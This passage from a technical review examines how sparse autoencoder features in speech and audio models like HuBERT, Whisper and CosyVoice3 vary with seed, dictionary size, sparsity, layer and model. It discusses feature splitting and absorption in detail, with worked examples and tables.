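| Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Strictly recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. Agreement between the pairings can mislead when the similarity is low. In one such pair, an automatic description linked the first feature to the word "average" and its partner to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens with different seeds might also fall well short of full recovery, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the data.

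The speech studies are at opposite ends of this range. Aparin and colleagues used 500 million vectors (200,000 batches of 2,500). Parra's TIMIT frames numbered less than a sixth of the smallest budget that Ghosh and colleagues tested, and neighbouring frames of speech resemble each other. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the design Parra used, did better in the language-model tests, with 28 per cent of features strictly recovered at 5 million tokens. Still, Parra's feature numbers are the least likely in this literature to hold up after retraining.

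An unstable feature is not necessarily noise. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change with the seed add little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. In a speech model such as HuBERT, one dictionary might have separate features for "s" and "sh". A second dictionary might have one feature that fires on both sounds and another that fires only on "s" and adds the difference. Both pairs can rebuild the same vectors because their directions span the same plane. The first dictionary would have two features selective for a single phoneme and the second would have one, even though HuBERT's activations are identical.

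### Feature splitting and absorption

Dictionary size and L0 change the features more predictably than the seed does. The better-known effect is feature splitting, where a small dictionary might have one feature for voiceless stops and a larger one might have separate features for [p], [t] and [k]. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, where one feature fires on words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on those that begin with a capital "L".

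Chanin and colleagues also describe a less visible effect, feature absorption. One SAE had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A second feature, specific to "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with s" direction as the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Setting this second feature to zero harmed the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. This harm disappeared when they first removed the "starts with s" component from the feature's direction.

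Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser without worsening reconstruction. Suppose HuBERT represents a [t] as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for stops in general and one for [t] in particular. If an SAE has a feature for each direction, two features must be active and the L1 penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. If its [t] feature points along the sum instead, only that feature must be active, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty is about 1.41. The stop feature can stay at zero on every [t] while firing on [p] and [k].

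Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with a more common one, the SAE merged the common direction into the rarer feature, and the common feature no longer fired when the rarer one was present. Speech has many such hierarchies, since every [t] is a stop and every stop is a consonant.

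The effect on the number of selective features depends on the labels and the score. For the class of voiceless stops, the table assumes a recording with equal numbers of [p], [t] and [k] frames, and features that fire on no other frames.

| Dictionary | Features with a phoneme label (majority-label rule) | Features with precision above 0.5 for the class | Best F1 for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
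| One stop feature | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Split into [p], [t] and [k] | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| A stop feature and a [t] feature, both firing on [t] | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| The same two, after absorption | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |

Splitting raises the number of selective features if the criterion is precision, and the increase is larger with phoneme labels than with broad classes. It lowers the number of features that pass an F1 threshold for the class, in this example from one to none if the threshold is above 0.5. Absorption of a single phone changes neither count and shows up only as lower recall. If a [k] feature also takes over [k] from the stop feature, the stop feature fires only on [p], so it looks like a [p] detector and gets that label, and the precision-based count rises by one.

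Absorption can also make broadly active features disappear. A voicing feature should fire on vowels, nasals and other voiced consonants, but the SAE can use fewer active features per input if its vowel features also include the voicing direction. The voicing feature would then fire only on consonants, and a chart of class means would show one fewer broad feature even though the speech model had not changed.

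Absorption has the opposite effect in removal experiments, where it makes information look more distributed. Deleting the stop feature after absorption does not remove the information that a [t] is a stop, because the [t] feature carries it, so a researcher has to delete the narrow features as well. Aparin and colleagues removed 1,152 features before a classifier could no longer detect the letter "A". Some of these may have been narrow features of this kind, although they did not test for this.

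Chanin and colleagues tested language-model SAEs and found that absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have features with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. If speech behaves the same way, Parra's denser code should contain more broad features than the *AudioSAE* dictionaries, even if the two studies had used the same layer of the same model. None of the SAEs matched a linear probe at recognising first letters, and Chanin and colleagues doubt that tuning size and sparsity alone will solve absorption.

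Their method of detecting absorption would need changes to work on phones. It first collects the features for a property, adding one at a time as long as each raises the combined F1 score by more than 0.03. It then looks for inputs that all of these features miss but a linear probe classifies correctly. "Short" is one of thousands of words that start with "s", so adding its feature barely changes F1. That feature is left out, and the method can still detect that the others miss "short". But a [t] feature covers a third of the voiceless stops in the table, so adding it would raise F1 from 0.8 to 1.0. The method would count it as part of a split and find no absorption.

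Larger dictionaries may eventually recover the broad features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a representation is built from a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. For hierarchies such as geography and species, the SAEs recovered each level best at the two largest sizes. Some broad features faded as the dictionary grew and then returned. A stop feature missing from a dictionary of 6,144 might therefore come back in one of 100,000.

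The mathematical argument is harder to apply to phones. The proof that the basic features are unique assumes that every combination of up to a certain number of them occurs in the data, but a frame rarely contains both a [p] and a [t]. Recovering broad features also requires a suitable L0, which nobody has established for speech. Running the phoneme labelling on the larger dictionaries that Aparin and colleagues tried would show whether the share of selective features changes with dictionary size.

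Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on five different collections of text, and between 26 and 59 per cent of features matched, depending on the pair. Speech SAEs could likewise differ in many features if one were trained only on TIMIT and the other mostly on music and audiobooks, even with the same seed and size.

### Sparsity without phone labels

*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* gives the most direct evidence on sparsity in audio, though not on phones. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 2,048 features on two layers each of HuBERT, WavLM, the music model MERT and the sound-tagging model AST. They kept 75 to 99 per cent of the features at zero, which left from 512 down to 20 active. Each input was the average vector of a whole recording by a professional singer, and the label was a singing technique such as vibrato or trill.

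Linear probes could identify the technique from the sparse codes about as well as from the original vectors, except at very high sparsity. With AST, accuracy held up to 95 per cent sparsity and dropped sharply at 99 per cent. The researchers then used the same codes to predict 88 acoustic measurements, including pitch, loudness and formants (the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels). Sparsity again made little difference to the predictions until it became extreme.

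What changed was the number of features that each prediction needed. The study measures this with completeness, which is usually defined as

$$C = 1 - \frac{H(w)}{\log_2 N}$$

where $w$ contains each feature's share of the regression weight, $H$ is entropy and $N$ is the number of features. $C$ is 1 if a single feature does all the work and 0 if all contribute equally. Completeness rose with sparsity and was higher for the SAEs than for the original vectors. The researchers call this expected, because a code with fewer active features has to pack the same information into fewer places. On this evidence, how concentrated a property looks is partly a consequence of the sparsity that the researcher has chosen.

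The comparison with the original vectors also favors the SAE because, at the same entropy, completeness is higher when there are more units. If 16 units share the weight equally, the entropy is 4 bits in either case, but completeness is 0.64 with the SAE's 2,048 features and 0.58 with the original 768 dimensions. The reported averages also cover only the ten measurements with the highest completeness, and the features may not predict those measurements well.

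The kind of property that the codes predicted best depended on the layer and hardly at all on sparsity. It varied most by layer in HuBERT and WavLM, where pitch was among the best-predicted properties in the early layers (3 and 1) and formants were in layer 12. So the choice of dictionary affected how many features a property occupied, and the speech model determined which properties were easiest to find in a given layer.

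### Layers

A result from one layer, such as Parra's from the last layer of a fine-tuned HuBERT, may not hold for other layers. In MelHuBERT, the neurons grouped phones most clearly in layer 8. *Listening at the Right Layer* (2026) compared layers in a range of audio encoders and found that using only the last layer lowered performance by at least 10 points in about half of the combinations of encoder and task, and by 38 points in the worst case.

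The features also change from layer to layer. Aparin and colleagues found matches in layer 4 for only 92 of the 6,144 features in HuBERT's first layer. They found 1,466 matches between layers 10 and 12, compared with 4,295 between two seeds at layer 10, so most of the difference between the layers is probably not due to the random seed. Whisper's late layers were more alike, with 2,692 matches between layers 10 and 12.

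The direction of change between layers can depend on how one measures specialisation. Aparin and colleagues found that the share of Whisper features specialised in speech rose from about 2 per cent in layer 6 to 3.5 per cent in layer 7 when they compared how many frames each feature fires on. When they compared how many recordings each feature fires in, the share fell sharply between the same layers, to a few per cent. They suggest that layer 7 encodes speech more locally in time, which fits both results, but they also used different thresholds for the two counts.

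CosyVoice3 shows the largest shift between layers, though the shift concerns text and speech rather than phones. Koriagin and colleagues classified features as mixed in 47.3 per cent of cases in layer 12, 40.9 per cent in layer 14 and only 4.1 per cent in layer 20, where 74.3 per cent were audio features. They interpret layers 16 to 20 as the stage at which the sound the model is about to produce becomes fixed.

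"Mixed" in this sense does not mean phonetically polysemantic. The /ohl/ feature is mixed but has one meaning, and a feature that fires on both /k/ and laughter would count as an audio feature despite having two meanings. The fall from 47.3 to 4.1 per cent could therefore occur without any change in how many phones a typical feature responds to.

The classification also depends on the proportion of speech to text tokens. CosyVoice3 needs far more speech tokens than text tokens for the same words. If nine in ten tokens were speech, a feature that activated equally on text and speech would have about a 96 per cent chance of having at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations on speech, and so being classified as audio. Token proportions may also have affected the result at layer 23, where 83.1 per cent of features were text features. Koriagin and colleagues note that the sequences from that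 layer were much shorter and consisted largely of text.

Another weakness of comparing layers at the same $k$ is that the SAEs reconstruct some layers better than others. With 50 active features, the CosyVoice3 SAEs explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance in layers 0 to 8 but only 82 per cent in layer 20. If a kind of feature appears to be missing from layer 20, the layer could still represent it in the 18 per cent of variance that the SAE did not explain.

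### Models

HuBERT and Whisper share few features by the IoU measure. The overlap is largest in layer 12, where 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 features have a match in Whisper. In the same layer, 3,164 features match between two HuBERT seeds. Aparin and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' different training data and objectives.

Differences in timing could explain some of the mismatch between the two models. Suppose each model has a feature that detects the same vowel every time and fires for five frames. If one feature fires one frame later than the other, they share four of six frames, and the IoU is 0.67. If it fires two frames later, the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43, and the features no longer match. Dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds avoid this problem because they receive the same vectors. Repeating the comparison with one model's activations shifted by a few frames would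 show how many matches are missed because of timing. Comparing the phonemes that the two dictionaries cover would also help, since both models reached about 90 per cent in the any-match phoneme test.

In the audit by Batra and colleagues, speech encoders spread the evidence for a label over more features than CLAP-HTSAT did. The tasks were event classification, music, emotion in speech, transfer to speech recognition and matching audio with text. The gap may reflect how well the labels in these tasks suit each model. CLAP-HTSAT was trained to match sounds with descriptions, which often name the event that a classifier later has to recognise. HuBERT's training has no direct counterpart to a label such as "dog" or "angry". With phone labels the order could reverse, with a few features per phone in HuBERT and many in CLAP-HTSAT.

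The same audit found that selectivity on clean recordings may not carry over to noisy ones. When Batra and colleagues distorted the audio, the overall direction of Whisper's vectors stayed stable, but the sparse features that its classifier relied on stopped firing, and the classifier's score fell more than with any other encoder. A [t] feature that covers most instances of [t] in an audiobook might miss many in a street recording. The studies of phonetic features in HuBERT used read speech from TIMIT or LibriTTS.

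How much a feature's strength matters also varies with the model. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* compared four codecs, which are models that compress audio into short codes, using 16 SAE configurations. Accent information lay mostly in how strongly features fired in codecs designed mainly to reproduce the sound, and more in which features fired in codecs designed to capture phonetic content. A rule that counts every nonzero activation equally would therefore miss much of the accent information in the first kind of codec, but less in the second. Applied to phones, the same rule could make one model look less selective than another only because its features distinguish phones by how strongly they fire.

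Some models may not suit an SAE. Aparin and colleagues also trained an SAE on the last encoder layer of EnCodec, another codec, but the number of features that stayed alive was only about equal to the number of dimensions in the original vectors. They concluded that the code was not sparse enough and left EnCodec out of their analysis.
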